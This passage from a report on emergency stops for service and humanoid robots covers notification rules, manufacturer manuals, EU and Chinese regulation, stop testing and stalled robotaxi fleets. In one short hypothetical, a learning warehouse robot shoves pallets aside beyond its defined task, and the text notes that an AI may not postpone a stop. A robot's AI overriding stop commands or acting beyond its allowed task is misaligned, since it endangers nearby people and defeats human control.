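The Osaka police also want a map and evidence of the robot's structure and performance. As evidence, they accept a certificate from a safety review by a body such as the Robot Delivery Association. Providers need not file for every trip, since one notification can cover continued use of the same place over a period, according to the Kyoto police.

The provider then receives a notification number, which it must display where people can easily see it. Under Tokyo Metropolitan Police procedures, the number consists of the commission's name, the year and month of filing and a serial number. The robot must also carry a prescribed sign, which a Metropolitan Police leaflet shows as 10 by 6.35 centimetres. The sign is compulsory even if somebody controls the robot while walking next to it, although that person does not have to file anything.

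Tokyo's police send copies of this information to every station whose area the robot will enter, and the Ishikawa police instruct stations to brief their officers on what providers have filed. Officers can therefore learn where the emergency stop button is before they encounter the robot. The commission may also demand reports from providers and, as the Saitama police note, send staff into the remote-control site to inspect records and question people.

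This scheme is good for authorities, and other countries could copy most of it. It is less useful to a pedestrian whose foot is under a wheel, because neither the sign nor the number shows how to stop the robot or gives a telephone number. The pedestrian would have to call the police, who would look up the number and call the control site. If each call takes two minutes, the operator learns of the accident after four minutes.

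The number also identifies the company that filed, not the individual robot. A provider with a hundred robots could receive a call about "the one outside the station" and not know which robot the caller means. An inexpensive sticker with a telephone number and a robot number would solve both problems.

Providers use the same form to report changes, so moving the stop button should lead to a new filing. But the form covers the stop's design rather than its current condition, and it has no obvious place to report a broken button or a software update that makes the robot take longer to stop.

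### What Hyundai's DAL-e manual explains

DAL-e is a showroom robot that greets customers, explains cars and leads people to exhibits. It is 1.15 metres tall and weighs an estimated 75 to 80 kilograms. Hyundai Motor Company's *Service Robot DAL.e User Manual* (2020) has a two-page section on the emergency stop.

Some of the information Hyundai provides is good because a customer can understand it without training. Hyundai explains that the emergency stop button cuts power to the motor drives, and says when to press it, for instance if the robot behaves abnormally or gives off smoke. The robot's screen then displays a message that somebody has pressed the button and asks people to contact staff.

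The button for stopping Hyundai's DAL-e robot is on its back, so a person using it has to stand where Hyundai warns people not to, because the robot has no sensors there. However, a diagram elsewhere in the manual shows the laser scanner covering all 360 degrees, so a reader can't tell how well DAL-e detects a person reaching for the button.

The recovery instructions in Hyundai's DAL-e manual are worse. The user removes a rear cover and turns the button clockwise, or presses "Restart" on the screen. Power returns to the motor drives and the robot operates normally again. Hyundai mentions no separate start command, no check for people nearby and no staff code for the Restart button, although staff must enter a code when they first start the system. Perhaps DAL-e waits for a customer's command before it moves, but it is also designed to set off by itself after a long wait. The design conflicts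 with ISO 13850 if releasing the button can start the robot, and the manual should say so if it can't.

The tablet app is even more confusing. Its EMERGENCY STOP button connects the tablet to the robot, stops the robot in an emergency and disconnects the tablet. An operator who taps the button while driving DAL-e towards a customer has to trust that this tap will stop the robot. Connecting the tablet also brings up the emergency stop message on the robot's screen, and the next step in the instructions is to drive the robot. Customers may therefore see the robot moving while its screen shows a message that somebody has stopped it.

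The lights on DAL-e's legs do not settle the matter:

| Lights | Meaning in the manual |
|---|---|
| Steady white, all lamps | The system is on, or the robot is driving forwards or backwards |
| Red, circling | Warning or notice |
| Red, flashing | Charging, with the battery at 20% or less |
| No pattern listed | Emergency stop |

A customer who sees white lights can't tell a waiting robot from one that is driving, and flashing red may mean only that the battery is low.

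The manual also omits much of what staff would need if somebody were hurt. Hyundai does not explain whether the arms drop or the wheels lock after an emergency stop, or how to free a trapped person. When the robot detects an object caught in its arm or neck, Hyundai tells users to remove the object and then reboot. Users should press the emergency stop first, because the object could be a child's hand.

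The manual dates from December 2020, before the EU adopted its Regulation, so it would be unfair to judge it by those rules. But most of its faults would be easy to correct. Hyundai could give the emergency stop its own light pattern, add a separate Connect button to the app, and include half a page on what the arms and wheels do.

### When the stop has changed or failed

Staff learn how a robot stops by watching it, so a software update can make what they have learned wrong. Suppose an update lets a shop robot carry heavier loads and lengthens its stopping distance from 0.7 to 1.1 metres. A worker used to stepping in front of it at one metre would be hit.

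A useful notice for this update would fit into a text message: "From Monday, robots 12 to 40 need 1.1 metres to stop, not 0.7. Stay further away. Test the red button before opening." A line in the release notes is not enough, because the people who walk in front of the robot don't read them. The notice should arrive before the software, and the robot should keep its old load limit until somebody on site has confirmed reading the notice.

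Hyundai's manual for its DAL-e robot shows how easily this information can fail to reach people. DAL-e's developers update its software irregularly, as needed, and the interval for regular inspections is "undetermined". Hyundai also reserves the right to change the specifications without notice. That is normal for screen menus, but a manufacturer should give notice of any change that affects stopping.

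The law only partly fills this gap. Staff can discover that the software has changed, because the Regulation requires the machine to identify its software. A manufacturer that finds its product does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities immediately if there is a risk. The article that sets out these duties does not require the manufacturer to tell the people using the robot.

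If the emergency stop fails, staff should take the robot out of service, label it and cover the broken button so that nobody relies on it if the robot is switched on by mistake. They must not keep the robot running with a sign reading "button out of order", because the emergency stop must work at all times. If only the remote stop has failed, the control room needs an alarm that identifies the robot, and people beside the robot need to know that nobody can stop it remotely.

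### A notice for a shop robot

The following notice is for a wheeled robot with a stop button at each end and wheels that roll freely after a stop on a level floor.

> **This robot moves by itself.**
>
> To stop it, press a red button (front or back). Anyone may press.
>
> Once it has stopped, you can push it away. Goods may slide off.
>
> Is somebody hurt or trapped? Leave the button pressed in and call [number].
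>
> Only staff may restart the robot.
>
> Robot 14 · 42 kg

At four words a second, the whole notice takes about 13 seconds to read, which is too long for somebody in danger. The first two lines take less than five seconds, and the rest is for whoever comes to help. Those two lines should be in much larger type, with a picture of a hand pressing a red button for people who can't read them.

"Anyone may press" is the most important phrase, because a customer who doesn't know they are allowed to press the button might go looking for an employee instead. The notice belongs above the button, since ISO 13850 advises against putting words on the button itself. A robot whose wheels lock would need "lift here" and an arrow instead of the line about pushing the robot, and a humanoid would need a warning to stay far enough away that it can't fall on anyone.

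### Whether notices shift the blame

Some people will object that this information mainly protects the company, because once a warning is on the robot, the manufacturer can argue that the injured person should have read it. The DAL-e manual gives this objection some support. Its first warning disclaims responsibility for injuries from any use outside the robot's intended purpose. The manual also advises against standing behind the robot, which leaves showroom visitors to make up for missing sensors even though they will never see the manual.

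The European Union requires manufacturers to design for safety first, then add protective measures, and inform users last, as in ISO 12100. Manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a visitor wandering behind a showroom robot.

This order also has a practical reason. Suppose 60% of customers notice a warning, 80% of those read it and 85% of those understand it. About 41% of customers would then know what it says, and some of them will forget it when the robot comes towards them. A rear sensor works for all customers, including the 59% who don't know what the warning says.

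Leaving the information out would not make anybody safer, however. Even with the best design, a stranger won't know that they may press the button, and a rescuer won't know that the arm will drop, unless they are told. Specific information can also make it easier to hold a company to account. If a manufacturer states that its robot stops within 0.7 metres, a shop can measure the distance and complain if it is 1.1 metres, which it couldn't do with a warning to "take care near the robot".

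## What manufacturers must build, certify and support

Manufacturers have legal duties regardless of what they promise customers. In the European Union, these come mainly from the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. China is planning compulsory standards for humanoids, while the United States relies on voluntary standards and general law.

### Which robots the Regulation covers

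The Machinery Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including factory arms, warehouse robots and delivery robots. A company that builds robots for its own use, such as a delivery firm, counts as their manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties even if it never sells a robot.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is clearly excluded, and few people would need an emergency stop for one. A humanoid sold for housework is harder to classify. If it counted as a household appliance, general rules on electrical safety would apply, but the Regulation's requirement for an emergency stop would not. A 68-kilogram machine that can fall on a child shouldn't be exempt from that requirement because it does housework, and the European Commission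 would do well to settle the question in guidance.

The Regulation also excludes research machines for temporary use in laboratories and machines designed for military or police use. At trade fairs, exhibitors may show a robot that doesn't comply if a visible sign says so, but they must protect people during demonstrations.

Robots that manufacturers placed on the market under the old Machinery Directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale after that date. A shop that buys from a distributor's stock in March 2027 could therefore get a robot built to the 2006 rules, so the shop should check which law the robot's declaration of conformity cites.

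### The emergency stop requirement

Section 1.2.4.3 of the Regulation's Annex III requires machines to have one or more emergency stop devices. People must be able to identify, see and reach the controls quickly. The device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements or let someone trigger them. The rules on latching and availability match those of ISO 13850.

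A machine is exempt from the emergency stop requirement if an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not stop the machine any sooner or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. Portable machines that people hold or guide by hand, such as drills, are also exempt.

A humanoid's manufacturer cannot claim the exemption just because cutting the power makes the robot fall, if another kind of stop would lessen the risk. A two-stage stop, in which the robot kneels as a protective movement before it loses power, does lessen the risk.

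Under the Regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible. A manufacturer could rely on this rule for the few falls that no known method prevents, but an inspector could reasonably ask why the robot needed legs.

The section on stopping does not apply to the travelling function, which has separate rules on slowing down and stopping. Read strictly, the emergency stop requirement therefore covers a warehouse robot's arm but not its wheels. Manufacturers should still build one button that stops both.

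Machines that work together need stop controls that also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. If a robot arm loads boxes onto a conveyor, stopping only the arm could leave the belt moving with somebody's sleeve caught in it.

### Robots that change after the sale

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand foreseeable attacks and ensure that neither a hardware fault nor a logic error leads to a hazardous situation. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. An AI model therefore may not postpone a stop, even to finish its task.

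An autonomous machine with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes as the machine operates, must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour changes in the intended way.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns faster routes from experience. Its designer can foresee that it will cut corners near the shelves, and can cap its speed there. If the robot learns to shove pallets aside with its arm, it has gone beyond its defined task, and the manufacturer has broken the rule.

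A safety controller can keep the robot within its movement space, but it can't detect whether the arm is pushing a pallet or placing a box on it. The rule is also hard to apply to a general-purpose humanoid, because defining its task as "housework" excludes almost nothing. Authorities should therefore expect manufacturers to list the permitted activities and the hazards of each.

Authorities may demand the source code if they need it to check whether a machine complies. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on millions or billions of learned numbers, which don't fit that definition. An inspector investigating why a robot ignored a person would learn more from the network itself, its training data and its test results. The inspector can ask for these under manufacturers' broader duty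 to hand over whatever is necessary to show that the machine complies.

### Who checks the design

Manufacturers assess most robots themselves. They carry out the risk assessment, compile the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. Some parts need a check by a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.

| Product | Who assesses it |
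|---|---|
| A robot with a conventional safety controller | The manufacturer |
| An emergency stop button sold separately | The manufacturer |
| A person-detecting scanner or safety controller sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| A self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function | A notified body |

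When the self-evolving system is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system. It can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning while in use, but it may not cover one that learned to detect people before the sale and hasn't changed since. If it doesn't, the manufacturer could assess the robot without outside help. This would be a poor distinction, because a network that has stopped learning can miss a person for reasons that are just as hard to find.

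Robots that learn on the job are harder to certify because they keep changing after the assessor has examined them. Showing a miss rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 detections without a miss. A fleet of 200 robots that each learn separately therefore needs about 600,000, and the results go out of date as soon as the robots learn something new. It makes more sense to let the route planning learn and keep the safety functions fixed.

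If a humanoid's emergency stop uses learned software to make the robot kneel before the power shuts off, that software performs a safety function. A manufacturer that lets the software continue to learn after the sale must have a notified body assess it.

### Support after the sale

When a design changes, the manufacturer must make sure newly built robots still comply. When the risks justify it, the manufacturer must also test samples of robots already on the market and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints. A good register would show, for example, that six shops in different cities had reported the same sticking stop button.

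If a robot meets every requirement but still turns out to be dangerous, a national authority can order the company to remove the risk, withdraw the robot from sale or recall it. Each member state sets its own penalties for infringements, which may include criminal penalties for serious ones.

Article 10, which lists the manufacturer's duties, sets no minimum period for software updates or for running the servers that a remote stop may depend on. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will partly fill this gap by requiring security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. A robot that works for ten years could outlast that support, so buyers should negotiate a longer period in the contract.

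### When a modification creates a new manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The change can be physical or digital, but it counts as substantial only if all of these conditions apply:

- the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it requires either a new guard or protective device that involves changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

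| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs an update that it planned when it sold the robot | No, and the manufacturer remains responsible |
| A service provider installs its own AI model so that the robot can work among people, which requires a new scanner wired to the safety controller | Yes |
| An integrator fits a tall cargo box, and the robot needs wider-set wheels to stay upright | Yes |
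| A service provider raises the top speed, and new settings for the existing scanner are enough to compensate | Probably not |

Adding a cargo box can make a delivery robot easier to tip over. A 40-kilogram robot with wheels 50 centimetres apart and its centre of mass 35 centimetres above the ground tips sideways on a slope of about 36 degrees. A loaded box of 15 kilograms, centred one metre above the ground, raises the combined centre of mass to 53 centimetres, and the robot then tips at about 25 degrees. Whether the modification is substantial depends on whether the robot needs extra measures to stay stable on the kerbs and ramps along its route.

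A provider can't avoid the duties by leaving out a scanner that the change requires, because the definition depends on what is needed, not what is installed. The definition is weak for the faster robot in the last row, because nobody becomes its new manufacturer even though it may need a longer distance to stop and may hit people harder. The provider should still measure the stopping distance again.

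The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they sell a robot under their own name or change it in a way that might affect its compliance. Private individuals who modify their robots for their own use do not take on a manufacturer's duties.

### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, where appropriate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override its output.

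The wording suits a humanoid well because it requires a safe state rather than an immediate power cut. It is weaker than the Machinery Regulation as a rule for emergency stops, since a menu command could count as a "similar procedure". It would also have applied to few robots, because AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and only if the law requires a third party to assess that product. A delivery robot whose AI plans routes while a conventional controller handles safety would normally not be covered.

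The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these rules apply to machinery. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Until then, AI in machinery was due to come under both laws. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply, and Article 14 is not one of them.

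The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. Either body can block them within two months, or four if it extends the deadline. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Commission's rules must reflect the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists these as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. Human oversight is also included, because Article 14, which covers it, is in the part of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect. However, the Commission only has to reflect these duties and can word them differently, so the stop button requirement may take a different form.

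| Period | Rules for a new robot with high-risk AI |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same Regulation with added AI requirements |

Manufacturers must therefore fit an emergency stop even before the delegated acts are in place. Until then, only the AI-specific duties are missing, such as those on training data and incident reports. These duties would have been delayed even if machinery had not been moved, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028.

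EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use European standards written for the AI Act to show that the AI in their machines complies. Member states may also let manufacturers test high-risk AI for machinery in real conditions before sale, under national frameworks that the states must notify to the Commission.

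### The case for the change and the case against it

The main benefit for manufacturers is that they should need only one assessment. Previously, a company selling a robot with an AI collision-avoidance system might have had to assess the AI under one law and the complete robot under another. Machine assessors also understand stopping distances and contactors that weld shut, which matter more to the safety of a trapped person than a general policy on AI oversight.

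How much duplication there was is open to question, and the Omnibus's own recitals differ on it. One says that applying both laws to machinery might lead to overlaps, while another says that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German commission for workplace safety and standards, records that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

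Consumers and workers have reasons to worry. EUROGIP notes that lawmakers intended to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the real effect depends on delegated acts the Commission has yet to adopt. These acts will contain health and safety requirements, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A home robot that stops reliably but films its owner in the bathroom could meet the health and safety requirements while violating the owner's fundamental rights. Data protection law addresses part of this problem but doesn't specify how to design the robot.

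The more serious loss for stop controls is a duty on the organisations that use robots. Article 26 of the AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The delegated acts don't have to reflect that article, and the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses those who make and sell machines. Manufacturers are right that machinery law is the better place for rules on building a stop, but it is poorly suited to ensuring that someone is ready to use it. That will now depend on workplace law and contracts.

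### China's nine planned standards

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. Xinhua reports that the public can comment on them from 3 to 9 December. Before any of them can take effect, the ministry would still have to approve the proposed projects and issue the finished standards.

One of the nine concerns ethics. The others cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026).

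The ethics standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots the whole time they are switched on. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact, and robots could not encourage emotional dependence. Each robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which would help investigators trace the responsible company after an incident.

Robots would also need a one-click switch, separate from the emergency stop, to turn off their emotional mode. If a care robot were gripping somebody's arm too hard, this switch would end the friendly conversation without changing the grip. Manufacturers should keep it well apart from the emergency stop, because a frightened person is likely to press whatever looks like an off switch.

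Rules on emergency stops and falling would fit best under mechanical safety, although Xinhua's report mentions neither. The data-recording standard could help people find out why a robot stopped.

China's February 2026 standards framework sets out the standards the country wants for humanoids, including ones for safety and ethics. The framework places no duties on manufacturers, but the nine projects would turn part of it into mandatory requirements, whereas many Chinese standards are only recommendations. The ethics project is aimed at places such as homes, care services and public spaces, most of which ISO's planned standard for balancing robots excludes. If the mechanical standard covers the same places, China could be the first to have binding rules on humanoid stops in homes.

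### The United States

US federal law has no general requirement that manufacturers fit robots with an emergency stop before selling them. The main standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary. It is the American version of ISO 10218 and has the same limits, so it doesn't cover robots sold to consumers.

The compulsory requirements come from general law. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Companies that sell consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. People injured by a robot can also sue under state law.

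These laws can give a voluntary standard legal weight. A workplace inspector can cite R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard, and a court can treat it as a sign of what a careful manufacturer would have done. Customers and insurers can also require it.

The American approach lets a company try a new kind of stop without waiting for a regulator to approve it, which is useful while nobody knows the best way to stop a humanoid. Its weakness is that inspectors and courts often become involved only after an injury or a complaint, and until then the company largely decides how much testing its emergency stop needs.

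### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a California company that develops humanoid robots, concerns such a decision. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

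The complaint alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures or incident reporting when Gruendel arrived. In impact tests in July 2025, a robot allegedly produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

Gruendel then pressed for an emergency stop to protect employees working near the robots. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises the allegation that the company at first seemed to cooperate, then more or less abandoned the effort. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and warned about the end of safety certification work. The complaint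 also alleges that Figure removed another safety feature because of its appearance.

Figure rejects the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit the "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that on 2 September 2025 Figure gave a change of direction as the reason, only weeks after granting a pay rise of $10,000 a year. These accounts date from the weeks after the filing and include no court ruling on the allegations.

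The allegation about certification is unproven, but it matters because a company can install a red stop button that works in every demonstration without having it certified. Certification would require evidence of how often the whole stop function fails, which is much harder to produce for a robot that has to stay on its feet.

European machinery law might not have settled this either, because it exempts research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. Employees who work beside prototypes depend mainly on workplace safety law and colleagues willing to object.

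California law presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer can show otherwise. But Gruendel is asking for lost pay and damages, so even a complete victory would not require Figure to certify an emergency stop.

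## What service providers must do to keep the stop usable

An emergency stop that worked when the robot left the factory can fail in use. Brakes wear, water gets into the button, staff park the robot with its button against a wall, and the remote operator who should answer an alert is busy with another robot. The manufacturer can't see most of this, so keeping the stop usable is mainly the service provider's job.

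### A safety system for the service

ISO 31101, *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots* (2023), sets out how to organise that job. According to *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023), an announcement by Japan's economy ministry (METI), earlier international standards for service robots addressed manufacturers, and none covered the businesses that run the robots. ISO 31101 covers services in places with both trained and untrained people, such as restaurants, hospitals and airports. It also covers trials, so a provider can't put off the work until after a pilot.

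The standard began in Japan as JIS Y 1001, published in July 2019. *New JIS as Safety Standards for Robot Services Established* (2019), from the Japanese research institute AIST, describes the standard's purpose as keeping people safe around guide robots and care robots in public places. The Japan Robot Association then proposed JIS Y 1001 to ISO as the basis for an international standard. In March 2026 Japan replaced the original JIS Y 1001 with a new edition that matches ISO 31101. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

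ISO gives "overall responsibility" for the service, including safety, to the organisation that plans and provides it. This provider may leave the daily running to an "operator agency", such as a restaurant whose staff load a robot and send it to a table. The restaurant is then responsible for operating the robot safely within the agreed use. A provider that itself combines the robot with other equipment also takes on the integrator's duties.

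A company that rents serving robots to 300 restaurants should start each restaurant's risk assessment by walking the robot's route. In one restaurant, the charging dock may hide the rear stop button, and a ramp outside the kitchen may lengthen the stopping distance. Another may have neither problem but have a play corner beside the route. The manufacturer's risk assessment can't cover these details because the manufacturer has never seen the restaurants.

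METI says providers should identify causes such as worn brakes and inadequate inspection. Providers must also train their employees, and one session a year is not enough. If half of a restaurant's staff leave each year and training takes place every January, roughly a quarter of the people on shift will be untrained on average. On their first day, new waiters should press the stop button and see what the robot does next.

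The manufacturer and the service provider have to share safety information with each other. The manufacturer explains how to use the robot, and under JIS Y 1001 the provider should clear up anything it doesn't understand before running the service. The provider reports what it learns in operation to the manufacturer, such as faults that recur across its restaurants.

Other clauses of ISO 31101 cover planned changes, emergencies, hazardous events, internal audits and corrective action. ISO suggests measuring safety by indicators such as the time without an accident, the number of near misses and the number of emergency tests. A provider should use such counts with care, because the near-miss count also falls when staff stop reporting, and 300 tests on ten robots leave 290 robots in a fleet of 300 untested.

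### How often to test the stop

The longer a provider waits between tests, the longer a fault that the robot's self-checks miss can stay hidden. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and the provider tests every T hours, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the chance that a press does nothing, is

PFD ≈ λT/2

The probability is close to zero just after a successful test, rises to about λT just before the next one, and averages about λT/2. This approximation works as long as λT is small.

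At an example rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a robot would have one hidden failure in about 11 years of continuous operation. The last column of the table shows the results for a fleet of 1,000 robots at this rate.

| Time between tests | Chance that the stop fails when pressed | Robots with a dead stop at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| One month | 0.4% | 4 |
| Three months | 1.1% | 11 |
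| One year | 4.4% | 44 |

An emergency stop with a tenth of the failure rate could go ten times as long between tests and be just as likely to work when needed. A provider therefore needs the failure rate from the manufacturer to choose a sensible test interval.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. Pressing the button of a parked robot reveals a broken contact but not worn brakes. If a monthly press finds 90% of dangerous faults and only a yearly inspection finds the rest, the average probability of failure is

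0.9 × 0.37% + 0.1 × 4.4% ≈ 0.8%

This is twice the figure for a complete monthly test, and more than half of it comes from the 10% of faults that the monthly button press misses. Someone should therefore press the button while the robot is moving slowly with a typical load, and measure how far it travels before stopping. Testing a humanoid also requires a clear floor or a harness in case it falls.

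At two minutes each, monthly tests of 1,000 robots take 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. That is a small amount of work for cutting the number of stops that don't work from 44 to four. The record of each test should include the robot's number, the software version, the date and the stopping distance. A stopping distance that grows a little every month is a sign that the brakes are wearing out.

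### How many robots one person can help

Stopped robots also need somebody to return them to normal. Suppose one remote operator looks after 20 robots, each of which needs four minutes of help every two hours. The operator is then busy for 80 minutes of every 120, or two-thirds of the time.

This looks comfortable, but requests don't arrive in an orderly line. The standard model of a queue assumes that requests come at random and that most take a short time while a few take much longer. If the operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time and each request takes s minutes on average, the average wait before help begins is

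W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With s at four minutes and ρ at two-thirds, the wait is eight minutes. Adding robots makes it grow much faster than the workload:

| Robots per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 20 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The model overestimates the longest waits because a waiting robot doesn't send another request. But a provider whose operators are nearly always busy will still leave robots stranded.

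Eight minutes is too long to wait for help with a robot's wheel on your foot. Putting urgent calls at the head of the queue reduces their average wait to about 2.7 minutes if the operator finishes the current task first. Letting urgent calls interrupt that task reduces the wait to seconds, so an operator needs to be able to park a robot that is working normally and leave it.

Sharing operators also shortens waits. If ten operators jointly look after 200 robots, each has the same workload as one operator looking after 20, but the average wait drops from eight minutes to about 13 seconds because all ten are rarely busy at once.

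This advantage disappears if all the robots stop together. Ten operators need 80 minutes to clear 200 robots, the same time one operator needs to clear 20. A provider that plans staffing around ordinary days may not notice the problem, because on those days help arrives almost immediately. If the number of operators doubles after 20 minutes, the fleet is clear after 50 minutes instead of 80, so on-call staff have to be able to log in quickly.

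### Stranded fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence of what happens when many robots need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delays that added to the congestion.

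San Francisco officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each by Waymo robotaxis during a December power outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The stoppages totaled at least 53 hours. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

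The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and rescuers, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing. SFCTA is the county's transport authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. A provider of pavement robots should have the phone number on its robots answered by staff who do not also handle routine requests. Otherwise, a fleet-wide failure will delay urgent calls, such as those about a person trapped under a robot.

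Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The example of 20 robots supports his view. If their requests triple, 30 arrive each hour but the operator can handle only 15, so each new trip adds to a queue that can't shrink. A provider should decide in advance how long the queue can get before it stops sending robots out.

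Clearing the queue in order of arrival may not work either. The legal scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars blocked others, so providers may need to free certain cars first. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

Waymo paused its service during the outage, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It is also giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they need less help. At a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor questioned Waymo's reliance on operators in the Philippines. Waymo's representative answered that the operators' location had made no difference and that the company could provide more help, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The number of operators probably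 matters more here than their distance, but remote operators cannot push a car out of an intersection.

A suspected system failure in Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the technology company Baidu, triggered safety stops in Wuhan, China, from 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 cars were involved. Some halted on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

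Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped as designed in Wuhan, but the company lacked a quick way to return so many of them to normal. Passengers could open the doors, though some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. One passenger's car stopped on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that the car's help system repeatedly disconnected his calls and that he eventually reached customer service on an ordinary phone number. Police reported no injuries.

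Waiting also drains batteries. Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A delivery robot whose computers and cameras draw 100 watts uses about 130 watt-hours during an 80-minute wait. The provider should keep that much charge in reserve, because a robot with a flat battery can't relay the operator's voice or drive itself off the road.

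### Japan's conformity review and South Korea's robot law

In Japan, the Robot Delivery Association, an industry body whose certificates the police accept, checks some of these arrangements before a pavement robot enters service. Its reviewers assess the robot, the remote console and the two together, according to its September 2023 presentation. If a provider pairs the robot with a different type of console, the association has to repeat the review. Using an approved system in a new environment or in a new way requires an additional review of the differences.

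The review is worth repeating because a remote stop depends on how the robot and console work together. If a new console delays the picture by 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 6 kilometres per hour travels another half a metre before the operator sees the danger. The console might also show the alert for a pressed stop button in a corner of the screen where operators don't look.

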